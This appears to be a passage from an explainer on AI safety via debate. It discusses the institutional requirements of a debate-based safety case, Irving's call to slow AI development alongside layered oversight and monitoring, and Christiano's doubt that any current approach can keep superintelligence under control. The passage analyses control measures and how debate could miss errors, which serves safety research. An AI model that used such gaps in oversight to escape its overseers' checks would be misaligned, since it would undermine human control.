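Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions as well as techniques, and the safety case relies on both. A developer would have to keep the data centre isolated, retrain the system often enough, and discard papers that failed a debate even when they looked valuable. UK AISI suggests regular external checks that the developer is following the procedure. Someone could accept every theorem about debate and still reject the safety case because they doubt that companies would submit to such checks.

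Irving is more optimistic about superalignment, but he still wants AI development to slow down. When Tom Reed asked him in an 80,000 Hours interview when that should happen, he answered "Now", though he thought it would be hard for any one actor to slow down alone. He also said he expects the leading AI companies to combine some form of scalable oversight with training in good character and a lot of monitoring. Under that plan, debate could miss some errors, but the other two methods would have to catch them.

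Christiano, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, expects better graders to help for only a few more generations of models. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises his view that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Christiano hopes that AI systems will find a solution while AI progress is accelerating. People would then have little time to judge whether the proposed solution was sound, and no known answer to check it against.
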